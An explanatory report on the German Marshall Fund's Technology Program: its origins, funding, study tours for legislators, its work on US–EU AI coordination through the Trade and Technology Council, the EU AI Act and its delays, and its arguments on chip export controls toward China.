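# The German Marshall Fund's Technology Program and US–EU coordination on technology and AI

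## What is the Technology Program, and how does it work?

The German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF) is a think tank in Washington, DC, that works on relations between the United States and Europe. Its Technology Program (also called GMF Technology) studies artificial intelligence, computer chips, telecom networks and other technologies that governments treat as sources of national power. The program holds that the United States and Europe should work together to compete with China in these fields, and it tries to persuade lawmakers and officials in both places to agree.

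Despite its name, GMF is an American foundation. West Germany funded it in thanks for the Marshall Plan, the US aid program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. The German Marshall Fund's *History* traces the idea to Guido Goldman, a Harvard academic who in 1970 asked the West German government for a gift to his university. The finance minister, Alex Möller, replied that the government would act only if the gift were much larger and created a new organization. Chancellor Willy Brandt announced the gift at Harvard on June 5, 1972, 25 years to the day after George Marshall proposed his plan there. All four parties in the West German parliament backed the gift of 150 million Deutschmarks. The new foundation received 147 million and Goldman's institute at Harvard received 3 million, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Creating a Transatlantic Bridge Builder*.

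A board of Americans governs the German Marshall Fund (GMF) under its charter. GMF's *About* page lists offices in Berlin, Brussels, Paris, Warsaw, Belgrade, Bucharest and Ankara, smaller representations in London and Madrid, and more than 140 experts and fellows. GMF publishes research, runs leadership fellowships, and gives grants to civil society groups, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe.

### Origins and mission

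The program grew out of GMF Digital, which worked on internet and technology policy, and the technology staff of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a GMF initiative on foreign interference in democracies. These two GMF teams were still separate shortly before the launch. In October 2023, Steven Bosacker (2023), GMF's senior vice president for innovation, invited European lawmakers on a study tour under the GMF Digital name. In February 2024, the German Marshall Fund's *GMF Launches Project to Pioneer Novel Technologies that Strengthen Democratic Resilience* introduced Lindsay Gorman as the Alliance's senior fellow for emerging technologies, who would lead a project on tools against AI-manipulated election material, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation.

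GMF combined the two staffs in April 2024, according to its *GMF 2024 Annual Report*, and made Gorman managing director. The new team was first part of a division called Innovation, alongside GMF's work on cities. GMF has since moved it to "Innovation and Competitiveness", which also includes a team on economic strategy. The Alliance left GMF on January 1, 2026, when it merged into the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that tracks disinformation and extremism. The Alliance's announcement, *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, described this as the end of the Alliance as a formal initiative.

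The program's stated mission, on the German Marshall Fund's page for it, is to ensure that "democracies together win the strategic technology competition with autocrats". It divides the work into three directions:

- **AI, democracy and the public interest.** This covers threats such as deepfakes in elections, and also the rules that governments write for AI. The main example is the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.
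- **EU-US-China technology competition.** Here the program studies China's growing technological lead and what democracies might do about it. One tool is export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, firms or uses.
- **Allied coordination and competitiveness.** The program compares democracies with their competitors in AI, cyber and defense technology, quantum information, biotechnology and green technology, and proposes ways for allies to work together. For several years the main official channel was the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum that the United States and the EU set up in 2021 so that ministers and working groups could coordinate trade and technology policy.

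All three directions rest on the assumption that the contest that matters is between democracies and autocracies. Someone who thought Europe's main technology problem was its dependence on American firms would probably set a different research agenda.

The German Marshall Fund's *Lindsay Gorman* biography credits Gorman with founding and leading the TTC's workstream on AI cooperation. She trained as a physicist at Princeton and Stanford and advised Senator Mark Warner on technology. In the Biden White House, she was a senior adviser on emerging technology at both the science office and the National Security Council. Outside the Fund, she is a venture scientist with Deep Science Ventures, where she focuses on AI and biotechnology.

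The visiting fellows have similarly mixed backgrounds. The German Marshall Fund lists a former British diplomat who now teaches at MIT, the founder of a venture capital firm, and Leonardo Quattrucci, who has worked for the European Commission's in-house think tank and for Amazon Web Services.

### What the program does

According to GMF, the program held seven events, released 18 publications and received more than 50 media mentions in its first calendar year. Its early work included a map of deepfakes in elections, a study of how US political candidates used TikTok, and a handbook on AI for election officials, written with the Alliance. It also built an online archive of election photographs supplied by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and a Mexican photo agency, Obturador MX. The photographs have content credentials, which are data attached to an image that show where the image came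 from and how it was edited. In 2025, the program published longer reports, including three on Chinese technology in Germany, Serbia and Central Asia.

The program's experts reach US lawmakers most directly by testifying before Congress, which GMF says they did twice in 2024. They spoke to the Senate banking committee about how export controls, investment screening and cooperation with Europe could help the United States outpace China, and to a House subcommittee about the security of US communication networks. Witnesses at such hearings speak for themselves, and GMF says it takes no positions as an institution.

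The German Marshall Fund publishes a monthly newsletter, *TransatlanTech Insider*, for a wider audience. The May 2026 issue, *AI Animates Transatlantic Ties*, is typical. It contains an account of the program's latest study tour, a summary of an article on quantum standards by Gorman and her colleague Alexandra Pugh, and short news items. One item reported that a US–China summit had ended without settling whether Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers. Another reported that Germany's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French AI firm over the American company Palantir.

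The European Cyber Agora is a yearly conference on European technology and security policy. GMF runs it with Microsoft and EU Cyber Direct, a project at the EU's institute for security studies. The fourth edition, in 2024, had tracks on cyber diplomacy, EU cybersecurity policy, AI in geopolitics, and companies' role in hybrid conflict. In 2025 the partners met in Brussels. According to GMF's *A Year of GMF Technology in Review*, GMF experts held sessions there with Denmark's technology ambassador on quantum computing and with a European Commission official on protecting undersea cables.

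The program's signature activity is the Transatlantic Technology Exchange, a week-long study tour for legislators. The first trip took place a month before the program launched. The funders are Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, and the Project Liberty Institute, part of a venture businessman Frank McCourt founded to change how the data economy works.

| Date | Travelers | Destinations | Funders |
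|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 12 members of the European Parliament | Washington, then Austin or Sacramento | Stiftung Mercator |
| December 2025 | 3 US state lawmakers, from Utah, Virginia and Massachusetts | Brussels and Paris | Project Liberty Institute |
| May 2026 | 10 members of the European Parliament | Washington, northern Virginia and Boston | Stiftung Mercator and Project Liberty Institute |

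The guests are people who write technology law. Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, went on the first tour. The Project Liberty Institute's *PLI Fosters Transatlantic Policy Exchange on AI* (2025) describes the second, on which one Republican and two Democrats met Brando Benifei, another of the Act's lead negotiators; France's special envoy for AI; and the director of the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act.

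The emphasis has shifted. In 2023 Bosacker told Paul Tang, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, that American audiences would benefit from knowing more about Europe's regulatory advances. By May 2026 the theme was the "AI value chain", meaning everything that goes into an AI system, from energy and chips to data and investment. The Europeans toured a data center in Virginia and met startup founders and venture capitalists in Massachusetts, though AI safety and accountability stayed on the agenda.

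Each tour leads to short papers with recommendations. After the December 2025 tour, the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* argued that children's safety and "redlines" (uses of AI that carry unacceptable risk) offered the best near-term ground for agreement. It proposed a standing dialogue on both among legislators from the EU, its member states and US states. *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, the paper on the 2026 tour, blamed European startups' troubles more on split capital markets and scarce venture funding than on EU digital rules. These arguments are reasonable, but a week of meetings arranged by the organizers shows what participants discussed and is only weak evidence of what holds back Europe's technology industry.

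### Who pays, and does it matter?

The German Marshall Fund (GMF) took in $49.7 million in 2024, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The largest part, $17.0 million, was investment gains. Institutions and governments other than the US government gave $13.6 million, private donors $10.3 million and the US government $5.6 million. GMF held investments worth about $162 million at the end of the year, a financial reserve that many think tanks lack.

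The technology work is a small part of GMF's spending. In 2024, GMF spent $2.7 million directly on its Innovation division, which covered both the technology work and the cities team. Its democracy work cost $14.3 million, well over half of it in grants and other assistance.

In February 2025 the US government canceled three of GMF's awards, with $19.9 million still unspent. GMF responded by cutting staff, professional fees and office space. The government had only suspended some other grants, and those resumed. This leaves GMF in an awkward position, because the government it hopes to influence can also cut off part of its income.

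A more familiar concern is who funds the German Marshall Fund (GMF). Its *Our Donors* page for 2024 lists the European Commission's enlargement department, Canada's foreign ministry and an anonymous donor as each giving $1 million or more. Stiftung Mercator, the German foreign office, NATO, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Taiwan's representative office in the United States each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, Qualcomm and Oracle each gave between $10,000 and $99,999. GMF's 2024 annual report also lists Google, once in each of those two lower ranges, but the web page does not.

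Several of these donors have a direct stake in what the program studies. Export controls affect the sales of American chip companies, the AI Act binds large AI developers, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The company gifts are small relative to GMF's total income, but a gift of a few hundred thousand dollars would matter much more to a team of this size. Donors can also direct their money to a particular program, according to GMF's *Support Our Mission*. The donor list sorts gifts by size, so it doesn't show which ones reached the technology team.

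The German Marshall Fund's *Funding Acceptance Principles* (2021) bar money from non-democratic foreign governments and give staff full independence in research, recommendations, event agendas and the choice of speakers. Senior executives review donors, and the board sees the whole list every year. GMF names donors on the publications and at the events they fund, but it allows a few anonymous gifts after review.

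The Exchange papers follow the disclosure rule by naming their funders. An anonymous gift of $1 million or more fits the rule less well, because nobody outside GMF can check whether that donor has an interest in the work. The rules also do little about funders' subtler influence over which subjects get attention. McCourt has shared a stage with Gorman at GMF's main annual conference, and the Project Liberty Institute treats the Exchange as part of its own mission. These facts show that the program and its backers share a view of what is worth discussing, but they don't show that a funder changed a finding, and no such case has come to light.

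Gorman built the TTC's AI workstream while in government and has since assessed the council at GMF, so she is partly judging her own work. Rules about donors don't address this issue. She knows what the negotiators tried and where they got stuck, which few outside critics do, but she also has an obvious reason to see the council as a good idea that needed more time. Her account is most useful for understanding how the council worked, while her view of whether it was worth the effort needs to be checked against the views of people who weren't involved.

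### Has the program changed any policy?

The program has gained access to policymakers in the United States and Europe. Members of Congress have heard from its experts, European lawmakers have accepted its invitations, and in 2025 it took part in what GMF describes as the State Department's first public diplomatic event on technology in Europe under the second Trump administration.

In its review of 2025, GMF names no law, rule or government decision that changed because of the program's work. It says the program "drove debate and impact", but lists only reports, panels, press interviews and diplomatic events. GMF also mentions German chancellor Friedrich Merz's decision to bar Chinese vendors from 6G networks, which is in line with much of the program's work on China, but presents it as background and claims no credit.

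The Exchange is probably the most likely route to real influence, since its guests go home and draft bills. That influence would be slow and hard to trace, because a lawmaker who amends a bill a year after a study tour has heard from many other people in between. Chips were the one subject on which Gorman took a clear public side that year. She argued in a debate broadcast on National Public Radio that export controls were an important tool in the AI competition with China, but by the end of 2025 GMF's own review described a US retreat on key AI chip controls.

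## What did the program want from US–EU cooperation on AI rules, and what happened?

The program's experts wanted the United States and the EU to agree on how to describe, measure and manage the risks of AI, and then to offer other countries a democratic alternative to China's approach. They did not ask for identical laws. The two sides made a modest start through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), but its ministers last met in April 2024. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments have mostly argued about digital rules.

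### How the Trade and Technology Council worked

The EU proposed the council in December 2020, shortly before Joe Biden took office, and the two sides announced it in June 2021. Their earlier talks on a more ambitious agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, had run for more than three years without a deal. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the council avoided many of the difficulties of those talks because officials would share information and coordinate policies rather than negotiate, so they needed no negotiating mandate or ratification. This also meant that they could not enforce what they agreed or easily trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

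The US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative led the American side, and the European commissioners for trade and competition led the other. They met about twice a year. Between meetings, officials worked in ten groups:

- technology standards, including AI
- climate and clean technology
- supply chains
- security of communications technology
- data and online platforms
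- misuse of technology against security and human rights
- export controls
- investment screening
- small firms' use of digital tools
- global trade problems

The governments dealt with some of their worst disagreements elsewhere, including antitrust, digital taxes and the privacy of data sent across the Atlantic.

The two sides also wanted different things from the council. Brattberg writes in *Adaptation or Atrophy?* (2024) that the EU hoped for better access to the American market and joint technical standards, while the Biden administration mainly wanted Europe to align with it on China. Chatham House counted eight of the ten groups as having some connection to China, yet European officials kept insisting that the council should not become a "China-bashing" forum.

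### What became of the AI roadmap

The council's main AI project was a plan issued in December 2022, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). It promised work in three areas:

- **Shared terms.** Officials would compare how each side defined words such as "risk" and "bias", then develop common definitions.
- **Standards and tools.** They would pick international standards to support together and build a public online hub of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy.
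- **Risks.** They would build a tracker of existing and emerging AI risks, using data on real incidents, and develop compatible tests.

The short-term goals were mostly preparation, such as forming three expert groups, writing work plans and setting criteria for choosing tools. Filling the hub and creating benchmarks were long-term goals with no dates. The roadmap also left both sides free to regulate as they liked. According to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), officials repeated this at a public event, saying that each side would keep "full autonomy" and that the council would produce no standards of its own.

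The US and EU did produce a shared list of AI terms. Their expert groups had started work by the May 2023 ministerial meeting in Luleå, Sweden (MeriTalk, *White House, EU Tech Council Report AI Tech Progress*), and published a first list of 65 terms at the same time (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*). They added 13 terms and amended 24 for the April 2024 meeting, according to the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

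Sixteen months after the roadmap, the AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) reported nothing about the hub or the tracker. Ministers did announce a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on benchmarks, risks and future trends.

The council's most useful work on AI was probably a voluntary code of conduct that US and EU officials drafted outside the roadmap. Unlike a glossary, it set expectations for companies building advanced AI. Brattberg credits the draft with laying the foundation for the code that the G7 group of rich democracies later adopted. The European Commission (2024) lists endorsement of the G7 code among the results of the council's January 2024 meeting.

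### Gorman's case for patience

Gorman had helped to build the council, and in June 2023 she defended it before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000. She gave this testimony, *The United States, Europe, and China* (Gorman, 2023), in her own name.

The commission had asked whether Europe and the United States were converging or diverging on China. Gorman said the direction on technology competition was "unequivocally that of convergence". Her main evidence was a speech that March in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for "de-risking" Europe's relationship with China. Europe would do this by strengthening its economy, using trade defenses more assertively, protecting sensitive technologies and working with partners. Gorman thought this was strikingly close to the strategy of Biden's national security adviser,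 Jake Sullivan, who wanted to invest at home, train more scientists and engineers, protect American technology and cooperate with allies. American officials had also adopted the word "de-risking", and both sides were subsidizing chip factories.

She acknowledged that American technology policy centered on China, while Europe mostly wanted to become a technology power itself and wrote rules that applied to companies from any country. Many Europeans distrusted American technology firms, and she expected the 2024 US election to raise new questions about protectionism. Exact alignment might never come, but she thought the US and EU should use the next two years to turn similar policies into joint ones.

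Most of this evidence came from speeches and strategies, which showed that officials had begun to describe China in similar terms. It was weaker evidence of how they would act when that required sacrifices. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), the co-chairs were more cautious. Aaron Friedberg saw growing agreement but said it was unclear whether the two sides would keep moving closer, and James Mann asked how long their alignment would outlast the war in Ukraine.

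Gorman's first recommendation was that Congress consider giving the council its own budget line for five to ten years, partly to protect it from "changing political winds". She also proposed a joint US–EU center to measure how much technology was leaking to China, including through theft. On AI, she wanted Congress to look for areas where American rules could match European ones, so that the US and EU could offer other countries a common high standard. Her other four recommendations covered export controls, investment in China, apps from autocracies and technologies that support democratic values.

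### Was the council too slow, or just distracted?

The council already had many critics. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered it an important platform but thought it had limited effect on AI because it was non-binding. Others dismissed it as a "talk shop". Gorman replied that new international bodies take time to set up, even when leaders on both sides support them, and that the "connective tissue" between officials was valuable in itself. She also said that the EU and India had already copied the model.

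At the same hearing, former National Security Council official Ivan Kanapathy (2023) made a different complaint in *Europe-China Relations and Transatlantic Cooperation*. He said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and US–EU quarrels over privacy and protectionism had "hijacked" a council that American security officials had wanted for joint action on China. He thought Europe was trailing the United States and only sounded as if it was converging. He advised Washington to act alone when it had to.

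Russia invaded Ukraine five months after the council's first meeting, and US and EU officials quickly used their new contacts to coordinate sanctions and export controls. That supports Gorman's claim that ties between officials matter. It also weakens her case for giving the council more time, since a very new council moved fast on a subject that both sides considered urgent, unlike the AI roadmap.

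Participants interviewed in Brussels for Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025) gave a similarly mixed account. They valued the work on Russia, a common charging standard for electric trucks and a system for spotting shortages in the chip supply chain. One European official had learned more about that supply chain from the Americans than from European companies, because the US government could compel firms to share information. Another complained that each session produced "politically correct statements, but little substantive progress". The twice-yearly meetings also pushed officials to announce something even when they had little to report.

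Gorman's only answer to the complaint about non-binding agreements was her hope that a longer-lasting council would build trust. This mattered especially for AI because the EU was about to make its own rules binding.

### Binding law in Europe, voluntary guidance in the United States

The EU AI Act was still a draft when Gorman testified. She described its four tiers, which became the basis of the 2024 law:

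| Risk tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, manipulation of behavior, some real-time biometric identification | Banned |
| High | AI in cars, toys and medical devices; AI used in education, policing or access to public services | Assessment before sale and through the system's life |
| Limited | Chatbots | Transparency duties |
| Minimal or none | Most AI applications | Free use |

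General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't fit neatly into these tiers because people can use the same model for almost anything. The Act therefore gives their developers separate duties, with extra requirements for models whose capabilities create greater risks.

The United States also took a risk-based approach to AI, but mostly through guidance. Its two main documents, both voluntary for companies, were a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by directing more than a dozen federal agencies to write standards and rules, and requiring reports on models that posed risks to national security or public safety.

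*Global AI Governance*, a 2024 GMF paper by Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, compares that order with the AI Act. Many of the order's provisions were non-binding and depended on what each agency chose to do, whereas the Act applies across all 27 EU countries and carries fines. The United States treated national security as central to AI policy, while the Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Europe also had a general privacy law to build on, which the United States lacked.

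These differences limited what a shared glossary could do. Two regulators can use the same definition of "risk" even if one fines companies for creating it and the other publishes guidance. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and the next president soon revoked this one.

### The 2024 plan: look outward

Julia Tréhu, a fellow in the program, and Raquel Jorge Ricart, an analyst at the Elcano Royal Institute, wrote a paper that grew out of two workshops GMF held for the European Cyber Agora. They accepted that American and European rules would remain different and asked what the two sides could still do together in other countries.

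They proposed sorting potential partners into three groups. Some countries, such as India, would be fairly easy to work with. "Regional champions", possibly including Kenya, would be harder to win over but could influence their neighbors. The "impossibles" would be unlikely to cooperate closely on any terms. The United States and the EU could then add AI to existing projects, such as the council's work on secure internet connections in Costa Rica, Jamaica, Kenya and the Philippines.

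Tréhu and Jorge Ricart also recommended:

- adding economic security and joint research to these partnerships
- offering partners practical benefits, such as data, infrastructure, research funding and staff exchanges
- involving civil society and human rights groups earlier
- coordinating more closely in international standards bodies

The paper's strongest point was that appeals to shared values would not be enough to outcompete China, because poorer countries needed data centers and trained people and would buy from whoever supplied them. This was more concrete than Gorman's call for a common democratic offer, though the paper did not estimate the cost of the benefits or settle who would pay.

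The plan also needed Washington and Brussels to continue to support the same rights-based approach to AI. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and they expected cooperation to lose momentum after the 2024 elections.

### What happened after January 2025

At their April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium, ministers "reaffirm[ed] the importance" of the Trade and Technology Council. They never met in that format again. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. In March, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, judged that the council was already ceasing to function in practice. PISM doubted that Trump would bother to abolish something so obscure, and noted that some Democrats shared his allies' doubts about the council's effectiveness.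 Two months later, Institut Montaigne called the council "effectively defunct", although neither side had formally ended it.

Gorman correctly identified the threat to the council in 2023. The budget line she proposed would probably not have been enough, because cabinet members could still have skipped the meetings even if there was money for them and for staff.

Trade then became the main issue between the US and the EU. In July 2025 the two sides announced a framework that set US tariffs of 15 percent on most European goods, including chips but not chipmaking machines. In that month's newsletter, the German Marshall Fund team said it was uncertain whether the deal would affect how the EU enforced its digital laws against American companies. The EU put the deal on hold in February 2026, according to the Associated Press's *EU hits pause on US trade deal as it seeks clarity* (2026). In May,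 EU institutions were still debating full approval and Trump was threatening a 25 percent tariff on European cars, according to Brussels Signal's *Brussels urges Washington to restore 15 per cent tariff cap before summer* (2026).

The framework did not stop the EU from enforcing its digital laws. In December 2025, the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for breaking transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President JD Vance denounced the fine as an attack on American companies and citizens. The program's newsletter said the conflict had been building all year, and contrasted Trump's deregulation of AI with the Commission's "at times ponderous rulemaking". When Rubio spoke more warmly about Europe in Munich two months later, the newsletter said his tone was softer but his core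 message was still that Europe must change.

Meanwhile, the EU was both applying the AI Act and loosening it. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, despite objections from American and European firms. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's rules on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and it was in force by late July. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates, and the Act gives the original ones.

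| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

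The delay has a larger effect than the dates suggest, because a system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules for its use take effect in December 2027 is exempt unless someone later modifies it substantially. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also simplifies compliance for more mid-sized companies and removes some duties that overlap with other laws.

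It does more than deregulate. Besides adding the two bans, it gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Many of the companies affected are American. Orrick attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of producing technical standards that companies could follow. American pressure may also have contributed, but the published changes don't show how much.

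The program said little about the Omnibus as it took shape. Its December 2025 newsletter listed the proposal among the subjects that visiting US state lawmakers discussed with members of the European Parliament, but took no position on it. If scarce capital is the bigger problem for European startups, as the program's paper on the 2026 study tour argued, lighter AI rules alone won't help them much.

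### Did the two sides converge?

Gorman said in 2023 that Europeans were beginning to see the limits of treating all countries alike in critical infrastructure, and Europe's policy on China has since moved in that direction. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make every member state screen foreign investment in fields such as AI and chips. By February 2026 the EU was considering a law that would let the Commission ban components from "high-risk suppliers", replacing voluntary guidance on 5G networks with binding rules.

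The United States was meanwhile leaving the position it had held in 2023, which Europe was now approaching. According to the program's December 2025 newsletter, Trump's new National Security Strategy described China chiefly as an economic rival, and Trump was allowing more advanced AI chips to go to China. Kanapathy's picture of Europe trailing the United States fits the timing fairly well, but he had also expected Washington to keep leading.

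The prediction was less accurate on AI rules. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the NIST framework, one of the main American documents behind the 2022 roadmap. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that conflict with White House policy. The order was awkward for the program, which was hosting state lawmakers in Europe that month. The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Act less demanding for now, but the act is still binding and carries fines, and the Omnibus's delays do not commit either side to common rules.

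Gorman warned about American protectionism, European distrust of US technology companies and political change in Washington, and all three proved important. Her main claim has held up less well than these caveats because she mistook the agreement between two unusually cooperative administrations for a settled direction.

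## What does the program argue about chips and export controls?

The program's experts want the United States and its allies to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. They also think American controls will fail if companies in allied countries take over the lost business. Gorman (2024) set out the fullest version of this case in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, speaking for herself three months before the program launched. The Trump administration reopened some chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026, but in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

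### Why the old controls no longer fit

Governments designed many export controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had to make sure that buyers of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, used them only for civilian purposes. Uranium, the classic case, becomes weapons-grade above a known level of enrichment, so regulators can set a limit.

Gorman gave three reasons why this approach fails for AI and other new technologies. First, there is no such limit to set, because the computing power behind a chatbot can also run a drone swarm or a surveillance system. She compared AI to the internal combustion engine, which also has no threshold between civilian and military use. Second, China deliberately blurs the line through "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing talent, research and infrastructure between industry and the armed forces, so nobody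 can be confident that a civilian buyer will remain civilian. Third, some of the dangers that worried her aren't military, such as human rights abuses, technical standards that favor autocratic values, and dependence on Chinese suppliers.

She concluded that the United States and its allies should control "capabilities, not only technologies", and should slow China down in a few important fields while advancing faster themselves. This reasoning justifies far broader controls than the old approach did. If officials can't tell harmless uses from dangerous ones, a Chinese hospital may lose access to the same chips as the Chinese army.

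### Why chips, and why allies

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Gorman called the hardware that provides compute the easiest of these to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm, but only a few factories can make advanced chips. She also warned that technical advances might make a focus on hardware insufficient.

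The main American controls date from October 7, 2022, and come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, and items for use in supercomputers or chip production. They apply to all of China as well as to named companies, and they limit what Americans may do to help Chinese chipmakers. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024.

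The United States can't do this alone, because important parts of the supply chain are in other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. These machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The German company Zeiss supplies ASML with optics, and Trumpf, also German, supplies the lasers. Japan also has several large makers of chip manufacturing equipment.

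The Netherlands and Japan introduced similar controls in 2023, but Germany had not when Gorman testified. Dutch controls can stop ASML from selling a finished machine to China, though they don't by themselves stop a German company from selling parts or know-how to a Chinese firm that wants to build its own.

### What Gorman asked Congress for

Gorman first asked for better analysis, proposing a National Technology Competitiveness Analysis Center modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center. It would sit in the Commerce Department and draw on the national laboratories, the Pentagon, industry and the intelligence agencies. Its staff would forecast which technologies matter, find chokepoints, and run war games to see how China might respond to a new control.

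Her example of what goes wrong without such work was BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In 2012 the US government let BGI buy Complete Genomics, a Californian firm. Officials later feared surveillance and military use, and put several BGI affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. But most of BGI's more than 200 subsidiaries around the world were not on the list. At the same hearing, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also asked for independent analysis. She wanted the Commerce Department to rely less on what industry told it, according to Nextgov's *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say* (2024).

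Gorman's second request was for Congress to give BIS more money. BIS had asked for $31 million more in 2024 than in 2023, but $16.9 million of that only covered inflation. It had also listed $14 million of needs outside its budget request. Gorman wanted Congress to cover both amounts, which would have raised BIS's budget by about $28 million after inflation. She suggested spending on software that traces shell companies and smuggling networks, and thought manufacturers could build location tags into controlled hardware.

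Gorman's third group of proposals concerned allies. In her opening statement to a House committee in 2023, she had already urged it to create a new export control regime and to screen outbound investment jointly with allies. The existing forum for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from the 1990s. Gorman considered it inadequate for technologies that affect every part of society, and wanted its successor to give serious weight to human rights abuses. A government could then refuse to sell a surveillance tool even if the tool had no military use.

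Outbound screening covers investment in foreign technology companies. An American fund can help a Chinese chipmaker grow even when American suppliers can't sell it equipment. At a minimum, Gorman wanted to restrict private investment in companies on the Entity List or a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

Gorman thought the United States could persuade allies to adopt such tools because it had done something similar with inbound investment. A 2018 law directed the Treasury to share information with allies, give them technical help, and offer lighter reviews to investors from countries with strong screening. The number of EU countries with screening systems rose from 11 in 2017 to 21 in October 2023. Gorman called this a "resounding success", though European governments also had their own worries about Chinese takeovers.

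### Reopening the Chinese market

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the 2023 export limits. The program's newsletter that month described the administration as rolling back Biden-era controls in the hope of discouraging China from becoming self-reliant. That was slightly wrong, because the Trump administration had itself imposed the license requirement on the H20 three months earlier.

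Trump went further in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Instead of refusing such licenses by default, the bureau would now judge each application separately.

The text in the Federal Register sets several conditions for the exports. Sellers must show that the exports won't leave American customers short. China and Macau together may receive no more than half the amount of a product that goes to users in the United States. Buyers must check their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the chips may not go to military users.

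The program's January newsletter noted concerns that the sales would fuel China's AI ambitions, and the German Marshall Fund team warned that enforcement would be difficult. Gorman's testimony helps explain why, since a ban on military use depends on telling civilian buyers from military ones, and she had said China was erasing that distinction.

By March 2026, the German Marshall Fund newsletter called the situation "AI chip whiplash". Nvidia had reportedly stopped making H200 chips for China, then restarted after receiving licenses and orders. A House committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, and lawmakers from both parties asked the commerce secretary to suspend Nvidia's licenses. The newsletter described the compute gap as China's "chief handicap" in the AI race and told readers to watch whether China could close it.

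### What if a Chinese company rents the chips?

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 2,000 H200 chips to train a model. A supplier needs a license to ship them to Shanghai. It also needs one to ship them to the company's own subsidiary in Malaysia, under a November 2023 requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So the company finds an independent Malaysian operator, which buys the chips and rents them out. The chips stay in Malaysia, while engineers in Shanghai send data and code over the internet and download a trained model.

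Controls on chip shipments don't cover Chinese companies' use of chips through the cloud, because no chip is shipped to them. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In her 2024 testimony, Gorman called access to equivalent processing power through the cloud a "glaring loophole".

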